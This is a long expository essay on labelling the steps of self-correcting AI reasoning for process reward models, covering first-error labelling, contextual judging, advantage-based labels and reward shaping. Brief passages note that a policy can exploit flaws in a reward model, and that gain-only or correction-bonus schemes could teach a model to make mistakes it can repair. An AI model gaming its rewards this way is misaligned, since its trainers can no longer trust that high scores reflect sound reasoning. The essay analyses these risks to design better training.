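# Whether the steps of long, self-correcting AI reasoning can be labelled right or wrong

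## What a step label is, and why backtracking makes it unclear

Process supervision is a way of training and checking language models by labelling each step of their written reasoning. The reasoning a model writes out before it answers is called a trace, or chain of thought. Somebody divides the trace into steps, and a person or another model labels each one, most simply as correct or incorrect. An outcome reward is a simpler alternative that depends only on whether the final answer is right.

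Step labels came into use when models wrote solutions that went straight from question to answer. Current reasoning models try an idea, make a mistake, detect it and backtrack. Their reasoning can contain several false statements and still end in the right answer, so it is unclear what it means to call a single step "correct".

### What people do with step labels

Labelling by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers train a second model on hand-labelled steps to label the rest. This process reward model (PRM) takes the problem and the trace so far and scores the latest step, usually with the probability that it is correct. An outcome reward model is trained only on final results and gives the whole solution one score. In most mathematics datasets, a program can compute the outcome reward by comparing the final answer with an answer key, so no learned model is needed.

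The simplest use of a PRM is to choose among finished answers. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) had a version of GPT-4 write up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition-style mathematics problems, then used a reward model to pick one solution per problem. The PRM picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model and 69.6% for choosing the most common answer. The two reward models had been trained on different data, so the team repeated the comparison at a smaller scale with identical training sets, and process supervision again did better. In an earlier paper, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues had found little difference in final answers between the two methods on grade-school problems. They advised using outcome feedback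 when only the final answer matters and process feedback when the reasoning must also be sound.

A PRM can also steer a solution while the model is writing it. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) sampled eight candidates for each next step, kept the highest-scoring one and continued from there. *PRO-Step* (2026) uses step scores in a tree search over answers that mix reasoning with retrieved documents, then trains the model on the better and worse branches.

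The third use is reinforcement learning, in which step scores become rewards and training moves the model that writes the traces (the policy) towards whatever scores well. Lightman and colleagues deliberately left this out of their study. Misjudging a step is riskier here than in selection, where it leads to one bad pick, because the same misjudgment repeated over a training run shapes how the policy writes. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that policies can exploit systematic flaws in a PRM without reasoning any better, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) attributes the problem to the PRM predicting correctness where a program could check it.

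Two more terms are necessary for what follows. A completion, or rollout, is a continuation that the policy writes from a partial trace through to a final answer. The value of a partial trace is the probability that the policy gets the answer right from there:

V(s₁, …, sₜ) = P(right final answer | problem, s₁, …, sₜ)

Value depends on the policy as well as on the text, since a strong model may reach the correct answer from a trace where a weak one cannot. Researchers often estimate value by sampling completions and counting how many reach the correct answer. They call step labels made this way Monte Carlo labels.

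### The first-error convention

Most work on PRMs goes back to PRM800K, the dataset that Lightman and colleagues released with their study. It holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Human labelers saw a solution step by step, along with the right final answer, and marked each step positive, negative or neutral. In the phase that produced about 95% of the labels, they stopped at the first step they marked negative.

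One solution in the data has sixteen steps for finding the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The third step incorrectly factors 200,000 as 2⁹ × 5⁴, and the labeler marked it wrong. The thirteen steps after it have no label, although several are true, including the statement that 20! contains exactly four factors of 5.

Lightman and colleagues gave two reasons for stopping at the first mistake. First, it made process supervision simpler to compare with outcome supervision. Both give the same information about a correct solution, and for an incorrect one process supervision adds only the location of the first mistake. Second, it kept the labelling cost similar, because a person without an answer key must find the first mistake anyway to know that a solution is wrong. These reasons concern experimental design and budget, and they don't imply that everything after the first mistake is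 wrong.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 3,400 solutions, mostly to competition and Olympiad problems, in which experts with doctoral-level training marked the earliest error. A model must give the position of that step or report that there is no error. Its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so a model that reports an error in every solution scores badly. Zheng and colleagues held that correctness after the first error is "ambiguous or debatable". For example, if a step finds x = 2 when x is 3, the algebra that follows may be valid but use the wrong number, and annotators have no settled way to label it.

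Experts had trouble agreeing even on the first error. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three annotators, out of up to five, agreed on them. Among the remaining solutions with a correct final answer, at least one step was wrong in 3.5% of those for grade-school problems and 51.8% of those for the hardest of the four problem sets. An outcome reward would have given these flawed solutions full marks. However, the label records only the location of the first error, so these figures do not distinguish errors that were corrected later in the solution from errors that were not.

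PRM800K leaves the steps after the first error unlabelled, but other researchers mark them as incorrect. *AutoPRM* (2024) describes a scheme in which steps before the first significant error count as correct and later ones as incorrect. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, trained a comparison model on PRM800K in the same way. Leaving the later steps blank is a weaker claim and easier to defend. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* and *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also still use the first-error test, measuring their PRMs on ProcessBench.

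### A trace that repairs itself

The convention of stopping at the first mistake lost little information in the solutions that people had at the time. Yang and colleagues point out that models writing short chains of thought rarely reviewed their own work, so the steps after a mistake were likely to be wrong too.

People seldom solve hard problems by going straight from one correct step to the next, though. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad, whose solution fits in a few sentences and uses no advanced knowledge. Only a handful of the more than 600 contestants solved it. Most tried standard tools that didn't work, and those who succeeded found the solution by experimenting with the geometry. Textbooks print the proof without the search that led to it. Xiang and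 colleagues argue that OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, two early reasoning models, include something like that search in their traces.

Models write more such text on harder problems. In the traces that Yang and colleagues analysed, words such as "rethink" and "reconsider" appeared an average of 2.5 times per answer on grade-school problems and 12 times per answer on problems from AIME, an American competition.

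A small invented trace shows the difficulty. In it, a model is asked how many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by neither 2 nor 3.

- **S1.** 50 of them are divisible by 2 and 33 by 3.
- **S2.** So 83 are divisible by 2 or 3.
- **S3.** That leaves 17.
- **S4.** Wait. From 1 to 12 this method gives 10, but listing the numbers gives 8, so it counted the multiples of 6 twice.
- **S5.** There are 16 multiples of 6, so 83 − 16 = 67.
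- **S6.** 100 − 67 = 33.

The answer, 33, is right, so an outcome reward would give full credit. S2 is false, because adding 50 and 33 counts the multiples of 6 twice. A labeler who follows PRM800K marks S1 positive and S2 negative, then stops there. Under the stricter scheme, S3 to S6 all count as wrong, including the step that finds the mistake and the step that states the right answer.

Neither treatment helps with S4 to S6. If the steps after S2 have no labels, a PRM gets no examples of good or bad repairs to learn from. The labels would be the same if S4 had traced the mistake to the multiples of 5, or if S5 had subtracted 15. If the steps after S2 are all labelled negative, the PRM learns to score catching a mistake as low as ignoring it.

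The problem also affects the score of the whole trace. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step probabilities to get the chance that every step is correct. Suppose a PRM gives S2 a probability of 0.05 and every other step 0.95. The full trace then scores 0.05 × 0.95⁵, or about 0.039. A trace that stops after S3 and answers 17 scores 0.05 × 0.95², or about 0.045. A selector that chooses the higher score would pick the wrong answer. Using the lowest step score instead of the product, which Lightman and colleagues also tried, produces a tie at 0.05. The two rules did almost equally well on their data.

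Yang and colleagues found a drop of this sort in practice. They collected two sets of solutions, all with correct final answers. In one set every step was correct, and in the other each solution contained mistakes that were later corrected. They then used three publicly available PRMs to classify each solution as correct or incorrect.

| PRM | Accuracy, no wrong steps | Accuracy, mistakes made and corrected |
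|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 0.79 | 0.27 |

A PRM that rejects a solution for containing a false step may be doing what it was trained to do, in which case the problem is in the training labels. But the first-error convention cannot explain the whole drop, since Math-Shepherd, which did worst, was trained on Monte Carlo labels.

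### Three meanings of "correct"

The steps in the example are hard to label because "correct" can mean at least three things. A step may be true, it may follow validly from the steps before it (whether or not they are true), or it may bring the right answer closer. In a straight solution without errors, these three meanings mostly lead to the same label, so a labeler need not choose among them, but in the example they lead to different labels.

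| Step | True? | Follows from what precedes? | Helps towards the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | yes | yes | yes |
| S2 | no | no | partly, since S5 reuses its 83 |
| S3 | no | yes, from S2 | no |
| S4 | yes | yes | yes |
| S5 | yes | depends on how one reads the 83 | yes |
| S6 | yes | yes, from S5 | yes |

S3 is the clearest case. The subtraction is correct, since 17 integers would remain if 83 of the 100 were divisible by 2 or 3, but the statement is false because 83 is the wrong count. A labeler therefore has to either penalize correct arithmetic or accept a false count. Whether S3 does any harm depends on the policy. If the model usually tests its method on small cases, the value after S3 may still be high, but a model that never checks its earlier steps has almost no chance of reaching the right answer.

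S5 is also hard to label because it takes its 83 from S2, the wrong step. S2 wrongly gives 83 as the count of integers divisible by 2 or 3. S5 uses it as the sum 50 + 33, from which it is correct to subtract the 16 integers counted twice. A generous reader reconstructs 50 + 33 − 16 = 67 and finds nothing wrong. A strict reader notes that the trace never states the change of meaning, and that without S2 the 83 has no source. Deleting the wrong step therefore does not leave a sound argument.

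Existing labelling rules mix the three meanings, often in one sentence. In PRM800K a neutral step had to be correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify, and a positive step also had to make progress, so one scale combines truth and helpfulness. The labeler of the 20! solution marked its opening sentence neutral because it only restates the goal. Jia and colleagues call a step erroneous if its conclusion is false *or* does not follow from the preceding context. S3 fails the first test but passes the second. *AutoPRM* adopts Uesato and colleagues' definition of a significant error, which covers incorrect reasoning and also any step that must be revised before the right solution can be reached. The second part of that definition tests a step's consequences.

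*VersaPRM* (2025) goes furthest in combining them. Its top grade requires a step to be accurate and easy to verify, to fit the steps before it, and to show a sensible direction. A top-grade step may correct an earlier mistake, and it may also go in the wrong direction as long as the approach is logical. These rules can accommodate S4, but they help less with S3, which fits its context perfectly but is not accurate.

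So two careful labellers could mark S3 or S5 differently without either making a mistake, and more training or more labellers would not settle the disagreement until someone decides what the label is for. Researchers have given four answers. Yang and colleagues label every step in context, so a step that builds on a mistake is wrong, and one that repairs the mistake or makes a sound fresh start is right. Others score a step by how much it raises or lowers the policy's chance of reaching the right answer, whether or not the step is true. Jia and colleagues propose judging the state of the argument, by removing any claims retracted in the trace and checking whether those that remain contain an error. The fourth answer is to leave the thinking steps ungraded and reward only the result, as DeepSeek did with R1 after trying PRMs and dropping them.

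## The view that every step can be judged in context, even after an error

On the first view, annotators should keep judging the steps in a model's trace after an error, much as teachers usually keep reading after a slip early in an exam answer. Teachers check which later lines depend on the slip and give credit if the student catches it. Supporters of this view want to keep step labels, and they attribute the difficulties with them to the convention of stopping at the first error. Lightman and colleagues stopped there for reasons of budget and experimental design, and better rules could cover the steps they left unlabelled.

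An annotator can defend each step label of this kind by pointing at the text, and S2 in the counting example is wrong whichever model wrote it or continues from it. Labels past the first error would also give PRMs examples of good and bad repairs, which they have lacked.

### Two rules for the steps after an error

Yang and colleagues proposed two rules. Under *error propagation*, a step is wrong if it builds on an earlier error without correcting it or starting a new approach. Under *error cessation*, a step is right if it corrects the earlier error or starts a new approach that is free of errors. A step that makes a new mistake is always wrong.

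In the counting example, S1 is right and S2 is wrong because it counts the multiples of 6 twice. S3 is also wrong because it subtracts that incorrect count from 100. S4 finds the double counting, S5 corrects it and S6 finishes the calculation, so all three are right. S5 would have been wrong if it had subtracted 15 instead of 16, so these labels show whether a repair is correct.

An eleven-step trace from the training data illustrates the rules. The problem asks which of five runners had the second-highest average speed. Step 5 gives 4 divided by 2.5 as 0.625, when the result is 1.6, and step 6 ranks the runners with that number. Steps 7 and 8 both begin with "Wait", recheck the figures and confirm the wrong ranking. Step 9 finds the mistake and puts the runners in the right order. OpenAI's o1, which acted as the judge, marked steps 5 to 8 wrong and steps 9 to 11 right. A PRM trained on this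 trace can learn to credit a check for finding the error, not for saying "wait". Under the first-error convention, it would learn nothing from either the failed checks or the successful one.

The rules are less clear about a step that doesn't depend on the earlier error. In the PRM800K solution about 20!, for example, the statement that 20! contains four factors of 5 is true regardless of the faulty factorization before it. The published definition of error propagation covers only steps that build on the error, so it doesn't settle how to label this one. Yang and colleagues gave the judge a stricter rule in its prompt. A step after an error scores 0 unless it makes a correction or brings in a new idea, so the statement about 20! would get a 0.

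The prompt's third rule applies only to the last step. The judge has the answer key and scores this step 1 if its answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. The last step's label is therefore an outcome reward, which affects how the results should be interpreted.

### What labels past the first error added

Yang and colleagues began with the finding described earlier that three older PRMs accepted fewer solutions with corrected mistakes than solutions without errors. Every solution in both sets had the right answer, so the test counted only wrongful rejections, and a PRM that approved everything would have scored perfectly.

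They then trained a PRM with 7 billion parameters on 1.7 million samples labelled under the new rules. They tested it on 800 newly collected solutions, whose steps they labelled by checking o1's verdicts against human annotation. In the results below, precision is the share of approved steps that were correct, recall is the share of correct steps that the PRM approved, and F1 is their harmonic mean.

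| PRM | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained under the new rules | 0.850 | 0.806 | 0.828 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.634 | 0.972 | 0.768 |
| Fine-tuned on PRM800K | 0.640 | 0.963 | 0.758 |
| Fine-tuned on the Math-Shepherd data | 0.613 | 0.994 | 0.758 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, as released | 0.863 | 0.376 | 0.523 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 0.936 | 0.351 | 0.512 |

The new PRM has the best balance, but the PRM800K row doesn't fit well with the reasoning behind the new PRM. The PRM800K model learned from first-error labels and still approved 96% of the correct steps, so leaving the later steps blank evidently did not teach it to reject repairs. Its weakness was approving wrong steps. Its F1 is also less impressive than it looks. The precision and recall in the fourth row imply that at most about 61% of the test steps were correct, so a PRM that approved every step could have had an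 F1 as high as 0.76.

The comparison also favours the new PRM, because its training labels and the test labels follow the same rules and both rely on o1. Part of its lead comes from agreeing with those rules, which the other PRMs were not trained on.

Choosing among finished answers is a more independent test of the new PRM. Given 64 solutions per problem, it picked a right answer for 81.6% of the competition-style problems in MATH500, against 77.8% for the next best PRM. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, it picked eight right answers, which tied for first. Its lead over the average of the older PRMs grew from 0.4 percentage points on grade-school problems to 8 points on AIME, where the traces contain the most reflection. Supporters of the new rules would predict that pattern, but it could also arise because AIME problems are harder and their traces longer. The team also reports better selection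 with its labels than with Monte Carlo labels on the same solutions.

The same team tested the labels after the first error more directly by retraining the PRM on the same solutions with those labels removed. For a third version, they again left out those labels but added enough solutions to match the total number of labels in the full set.

| Training labels | MATH500, best of 64 | AIME 2024, best of 64 |
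|---|---|---|
| Up to the first error, same solutions | 0.780 | 0.200 |
| Up to the first error, more solutions | 0.792 | 0.167 |
| All steps | 0.792 | 0.233 |

With the number of labels equal, labels past the first error did not improve results on MATH500, and the truncated version was slightly ahead at 16 and 32 samples per problem. On AIME, the version with full labels solved two more problems out of 30, a difference too small to mean much. Labeling the later steps does give a team more supervision from each solution it generates and pays to have judged. But a label on S4 seems to be worth about as much as one more label on an early step in another solution.

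Even that conclusion needs care, because the experiment tests the view poorly. Yang and colleagues ranked solutions by the PRM's score for the last step, and under the prompt's third rule the label on that step depends only on the final answer. Labels on steps such as S3 and S4 could affect the ranking only indirectly. The experiment measured only the choice of final answers. Comparing how well each version recognises a repair would have tested the main claim.

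Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonFlux-PRM*, used four older PRMs to select training data from 59,000 traces written by a Gemini model. For each PRM, they fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on the 1,000 traces with the highest average step score. The resulting models scored between 67.8% and 77.0% on MATH500, compared with 68.4% for a random selection and 78.8% for a set curated by people. The strongest PRM selected slightly better data when it scored only the final response and not the thinking before it. These results show that the older PRMs do score exploratory text badly, and that one of them did worse than random selection.

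Their replacement, also called ReasonFlux-PRM, only partly judges steps in context. Its training target for each step combines GPT-4o's judgment of the step in context with the step's similarity to the final response and to the previous step. Both similarity measures suit self-correction poorly, because a clean final response would leave out a check like S4, which tests the method on the numbers 1 to 12, and a fresh start naturally differs from the step before it. A further score for the whole trace measures how often a model solves the problem when it follows the trace's general strategy.

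Data chosen by the new PRM raised the MATH500 result to 84.8%, above the result with human-selected data. Much of the gain may come from the whole-trace score. When Zou and colleagues cut its weight from 1.0 to 0.1, accuracy fell to 81.2% on MATH500 and from 33.3% to 6.7% on AIME 2025. In reinforcement learning, adding the PRM's reward raised a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's MATH500 accuracy from 89.6% to 94.8%, compared with 92.8% for an older PRM. These results support training PRMs on thinking text, but they can't show how much the contextual judgments contributed.

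### Settling S3 by stipulation

An obvious objection is that error propagation settles the hardest case by definition. S3 correctly subtracts 83 from 100, and its only fault is the number it inherits. Yang and colleagues justify the label by saying that such steps compound the mistake and lead further from the solution. This justification depends on what happens after the step, and it fails for a model that reliably checks its work a step later.

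I think the objection is weaker than it looks for S3. The claim that 17 integers remain is false, and few users of a PRM would want it to encourage a trace that continues from it. Any labelling scheme needs some stipulations, and this one is easy to state and apply. The objection is stronger for steps that are sound but useless. An error-free new approach counts as right even if it leads nowhere, so a trace with ten sensible dead ends would get ten good labels.

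The rules are also hard to apply when a model corrects an error without saying so. For example, S5 gives the 83 from S2 a new meaning and never mentions the change. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, which tests how models handle false steps inserted into their reasoning, shows how much the definition of a correction matters.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), two annotators read 500 continuations and decided whether the model had corrected the inserted false claim or bypassed it. The study's automatic labels counted 119 of these as self-corrections, but the annotators judged 86 of the 119 to be bypasses. Typically, the model had continued reasoning without mentioning the false claim. The judge's agreement with the human consensus varied widely with the wording of its prompt, from 84.2% under a strict definition of correction to 63.0% under the study's original prompt and 20.3%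 under the worst of the four wordings. Confusing bypasses with corrections would undermine a scheme that rewards the act of correcting, but it would often leave Yang and colleagues' labels unaffected, since a sound step that avoids the error can count as right either way.

Dividing steps into types is one way to reduce the stipulation, because S4 then need not be "right" in the same sense as S1. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes solution steps, error-detection steps and fixed steps, which replace faulty ones. In the counting example, S1 to S3 would be solution steps, S4 would be an error-detection step and S5 would be a fixed step.

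The method uses these types to train a preference. Right after a mistake, training makes the model more likely to write a step that detects the mistake followed by one that fixes it, and less likely to write a step that builds on it. After S2, for example, training favours steps like S4 and S5 over S3. The training data contain 8,416 such comparisons. Each requires only the judgment that a correction is better than S3 or its equivalent, not that the worse step is wrong in itself.

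Qwen3-8B's average score on four benchmarks rose modestly, from 63.9% to 64.5%, or to 65.2% when GPT-4o added an explanation of each error. Step-DPO, an earlier method that trains only on a better and a worse next step, left the score unchanged. The scheme also assumes that the model notices a mistake immediately, because an error-detection step refers to the step just before it. But S4 refers back two steps, and in the trace about the runners the correction came four steps late.

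Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, split the label differently. Their PRM first looks for mathematical errors and inconsistencies, then uses what it finds to judge whether the step is correct and helpful. It scored 67.7 on a benchmark of subtle errors, compared with 64.9 when it made all the predictions together. The solutions came mostly from PRM800K, so the result is only weak evidence about self-correcting traces, but it supports separating correctness from helpfulness.

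### Whether people and models can apply the labels

Rules for later steps are useful only if annotators can apply them throughout a long trace. The main test of this is DeltaBench, which He, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* It contains 1,236 traces from three reasoning models on mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. Splitting the traces at blank lines gives about 157 steps each, so the team had GPT-4 group the steps into about 16 sections per trace. Annotators with postgraduate degrees marked each section for errors, usefulness, changes of strategy and reflection, which cost about $15 per trace.

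People can judge steps in context reasonably well. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, three annotators scored 0.74 on whether a section contained an error and 0.67 on whether it was useful. Two reviewers scored 0.84 and 0.61 on the same questions. This is good evidence for the view, since people agreed more about correctness in context than about usefulness. The labels do not settle S3, however, because they have no separate mark for a section that reasons validly from an earlier false result.

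The annotators judged 27% of the reasoning useless, and about 68% of the sampled traces contained no reflection that led towards the right answer. He et al. selected traces that were likely to contain errors, so neither figure describes reasoning models in general.

Models did much worse than people. The best PRM had an F1 of 29.2% at finding the faulty sections, and the section it scored lowest was faulty in about half the traces. GPT-4-turbo, prompted to act as a critic, scored highest at 40.8%, while o1-preview scored 27.0%. The critics got worse as traces got longer. DeepSeek-R1 was also 36% worse at finding errors in its own traces than in other models' traces, which is a bad sign for any plan to have a model label its own reasoning.

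These scores are hard to reconcile with the accuracy that Yang and colleagues report for their judges: 96.3% for o1, 72.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 66.8% for GPT-4o. But the tasks differed. Their judges had the answer key and read a small model's solutions to mathematics problems. High accuracy over all steps is also easier to achieve than a high F1 on the faulty ones. And the human checkers saw each verdict and its rationale before deciding whether it was reasonable, which makes agreement more likely. They rejected a third of GPT-4o's verdicts, so they weren't approving everything, but 96.3% probably overstates o1's accuracy.

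Newer judges are better, though much less so on long traces. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested several on Hard2Verify, a set of 200 human-labelled solutions to advanced competition problems with about nine steps each. It used a balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the share of faulty steps caught and the share of sound steps accepted. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7. On DeltaBench, Opus 4.6 scored only 58.4. Under DeltaBench's original scoring it reached 43.4, barely above the 40.8 that GPT-4-turbo scored in early 2025.

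Wang and colleagues improved on single judges by combining several. Each judge first reads the trace alone and lists the defects it finds, with the step, severity and evidence for each. In one version, another model then checks and merges the lists. In the other, the judges debate their findings under a moderator that is shown the discussion but not the problem or the trace. Three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, reached 82.3 on Hard2Verify after debating, 13 points above the best of the three alone. On DeltaBench they reached 61.5. The Hard2Verify run cost about six cents per solution, so price is no longer much of an obstacle to labelling every step.

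Most of the improvement came from pooling errors that individual jurors had missed. Accepting every defect that any juror reported worked nearly as well as debate, and better on two of six juries. Majority voting did badly because the jurors seldom named exactly the same step. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found a similar weakness in a check of 664 judgments. A model and human annotators agreed 89.3% of the time on whether a trace met a given criterion, but 80.7% of the time on which step was responsible. Judges can often tell that something is wrong before they can identify the step responsible, and step labels require them to identify it.

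The jury also evaluated 1,920 traces on problems from AIME 2026. It reported an average of 0.99 defects per trace when the final answer was right and 4.86 when it was wrong. One of the most common serious defects was extended reasoning from an uncorrected false premise, which is a description of error propagation. Nobody checked these reports against human labels, so the defects reported in traces with right answers could be mistakes that were later corrected, harmless mistakes or false alarms.

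When the model that wrote the flagged traces retried the problems, it got 71.2% right if told only which steps were faulty, and 76.2% if also told what was wrong and how serious it was, information that a right-or-wrong label omits.

The more serious objection to judging steps in context is that the judge must understand the problem well enough to solve it, or nearly so. Yang and colleagues concede that their labels are only as good as the judge's reasoning. The judge's mistakes also spread, because each label depends on the ones before it. A judge that overlooks the double counting in S2 will probably approve S3, and may then mark S4 wrong because it contradicts a count the judge accepted.

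An answer key helps when a trace ends in the wrong answer, because the judge then knows there is an error to find. It doesn't reveal that the counting example contains an error, because that trace ends with the correct answer, 33. The key is therefore least useful on traces that correct their own errors, which are the ones Yang and colleagues wrote their rules for.

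## The view that a step is worth what it adds to the chance of success

Judging steps in context requires a judge who could nearly solve the problem, and it gives the same label to a sound step that doesn't help solve the problem as to one that solves it. On the second view, both difficulties come from asking whether a step is correct. People label steps to pick better answers or train better models, so a label should measure how much the step helped the model reach the right answer.

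In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue that step rewards exist to produce more correct final answers. A model may have to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps before it finds a correct answer. A reward for correctness would discourage those steps, while a reward for progress would encourage them whenever they made a correct answer more likely.

Researchers can estimate progress, subject to sampling error, by sampling completions and checking their final answers against an answer key. This takes computing time, but nobody has to judge the steps themselves, for example by deciding whether S5 in the counting example treats 83 as a count or as a sum.

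### The counting example, step by step

The advantage A of a step is the policy's chance of success after it (the value V) minus its chance before it:

A(sₜ) = V(s₁, …, sₜ) − V(s₁, …, sₜ₋₁)

Suppose the policy starts the counting problem with a 0.70 chance of success. The other values below are also invented for illustration.

| Step | Value after the step | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| S1. 50 are divisible by 2 and 33 by 3 | 0.72 | +0.02 |
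| S2. So 83 are divisible by 2 or 3 | 0.50 | −0.22 |
| S3. That leaves 17 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| S4. Wait, this counts the multiples of 6 twice | 0.90 | +0.45 |
| S5. 83 − 16 = 67 | 0.97 | +0.07 |
| S6. 100 − 67 = 33 | 1.00 | +0.03 |

S2 lowers the chance of success by 0.22 because the policy often fails to detect the double counting. S3 lowers it by only another 0.05, since it follows from a mistake the model has already made. S4, where the model finds the mistake, has by far the largest advantage.

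Value alone would be a poor label because S3 has the lowest value in the trace, although S2 caused most of the fall. Setlur and colleagues describe the same problem in a search that keeps only the most promising partial solutions. In their example, one candidate step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a strong position, and another raises it by 0.20 from a weaker one. A search that ranks by value can keep the first step and drop the second.

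The advantages add up to the final value minus the starting value, 1.00 − 0.70 = 0.30, because the intermediate values cancel. S2 and S3 together lower the value by 0.27, and S4 reverses that drop and adds another 0.18. The extra 0.18 makes sense because after S1 the model could still have double counted, whereas after S4 it has found that error.

A direct solution that never double-counted would also total 0.30, so a model gains nothing by making a mistake in order to repair it. A scheme that added a bonus for each correction could reward such mistakes. If the model tries a sensible approach and abandons it with its chances of success unchanged, the advantages of those steps add up to zero.

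### When extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell described the general principle in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). Their method, potential-based reward shaping, gives every state a number called its potential. Each move from a state s to a state s′ then earns an extra reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ is the potential, and γ is the discount factor, which equals 1 when later rewards count as much as earlier ones. For a language model, a state is a problem together with a partial trace.

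With γ = 1, the extra rewards for a trace add up to Φ(end) − Φ(start). Φ(start) depends only on the problem, so the model can't influence it. If Φ is zero for every finished trace, all traces on the same problem receive the same extra total, so the extra rewards don't change which policy is best.

Using value as the potential departs slightly from this, because a finished trace has a value of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The departure is harmless. If R is the outcome reward, V₀ the value at the start and α the weight on the advantages, the total reward is:

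R + α(R − V₀) = (1 + α)R − αV₀

This is the outcome reward on a different scale, so it ranks policies in the same order.

The guarantee holds only if the potential is a fixed function of the state, the extra rewards use the same discount factor as the training, and losses count as fully as gains. If a team rewarded only gains, so as not to discourage exploration, the example would get 0.57 and a direct solution whose value rose steadily would get 0.30. This would teach the model to make mistakes that it can repair.

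Training must also credit a step with the extra rewards that come after it, because the cancellation happens only over the whole trace. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, credit each step only with its own extra reward. They use a general-purpose model to estimate the probability that the step made progress, then standardize the estimate and add it to the usual training signal. They note that this is not potential-based shaping and can change what the policy converges to.

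One of their two test environments, a simulated shopping site, shows how that could happen. Before training, the agent mostly selected and bought the wrong products, so buying received low progress scores and searching received high ones. Credit based on those scores would have taught the agent to browse more and buy less. Fan and colleagues caught the problem before training and compared each action only with actions of the same type. The agent's success rate then rose from 59.1% to 72.2%.

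### Better estimates of the policy's own progress

Advantages can also improve training without adding any reward. The usual policy-gradient update makes each step more or less likely in proportion to an estimate of its advantage, so a more accurate estimate can improve the update.

GRPO, a widely used algorithm, gives every token in a trace the same credit, based on how the trace's final reward compares with the average for other traces on the same problem. If the average is 0.70, every step of the counting example, including S2, gets +0.30 before rescaling. Over many traces, S2 still gets negative credit on average, because half of the traces that contain it fail, but the signal is noisy. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network, the critic, to predict the value at each token.

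*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) found that PPO's critic was barely better than chance at ranking alternative steps, and replaced it with sampling. A language model can resume from any partial trace, so the method generates several completions after each step and takes the share that succeed as the value at that point. A step's advantage is the value after it minus the value before it. The completions are used only to estimate value, not to train the policy.

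Kazemnejad and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters on grade-school and competition mathematics. VinePPO kept PPO's tuned settings and changed only the advantage estimates, so the comparison mostly isolates the effect of those estimates. It was more accurate than PPO, GRPO and the other baselines, and reached their peak accuracy in as little as a third of the time, even though sampling slowed each round of training. They also found that most steps had little or no advantage.

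VinePPO would penalize S2 by 0.22 and reward S4 by 0.45, making S2 less likely even in a trace that recovers. Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model, was trained without a value function partly because of this concern.

Sampling completions takes a lot of compute on long traces, so later work returned to the critic. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, report that an ordinary critic estimates value poorly on long traces. In one trace, the model wrote a correct step and then the false claim "The only solution is x=0". The change in value was −0.992 according to sampled completions and +0.036 according to the critic. Across many traces, the critic got the direction of change right 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end.

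Their method, Tracking-Value PPO, has the critic add up changes along the trace instead of predicting each value afresh. It works with odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. By Bayes' rule:

odds after a step ÷ odds before it = P(step | success) ÷ P(step | failure)

Both probabilities are for the policy writing that step next, given the trace so far. The logarithms of these ratios add across steps. In the counting example, S4 raises the odds of success from 0.45/0.55 to 0.90/0.10, a factor of 11, so the policy is 11 times as likely to write S4 next in continuations that succeed as in those that fail. S2 is about 2.6 times as likely in continuations that fail. A value label measures how a step is associated with success, so it reflects whether the step is true only to the extent that truth is associated with success.

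Tracking-Value PPO needs no step labels or extra completions. Its average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was 41.6% with a 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 34.6% for PPO, and 45.9% with an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 37.5%. But it's doubtful that the gains came from telling good steps from bad. In a controlled test, the new critic correctly identified the direction of a change in the chance of success 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a standard critic trained with the same loss.

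The credit a step receives may also differ from its advantage. In the main setting that Wang and colleagues analyse, a token's credit includes all later changes in value, so it equals the final reward minus the value before the token. S2 then gets 1 − 0.72 = +0.28 and S3 gets +0.50, nearly as much as S4's +0.55. S2's negative advantage appears only as the difference between its credit and S3's, and the update can make S2 less likely only through failed traces. Tracking-Value PPO also beat PPO in a variant that credited each segment of a trace with its own change in value.

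### Measuring progress with a different model

Setlur and colleagues wanted advantages to add something that outcome rewards lack. Adding the policy's own advantages as a bonus only makes the expected update larger, without changing its direction, so they measured progress under a separate policy, the prover. A process advantage verifier is a model trained to predict how much each step changes the prover's chance of success.

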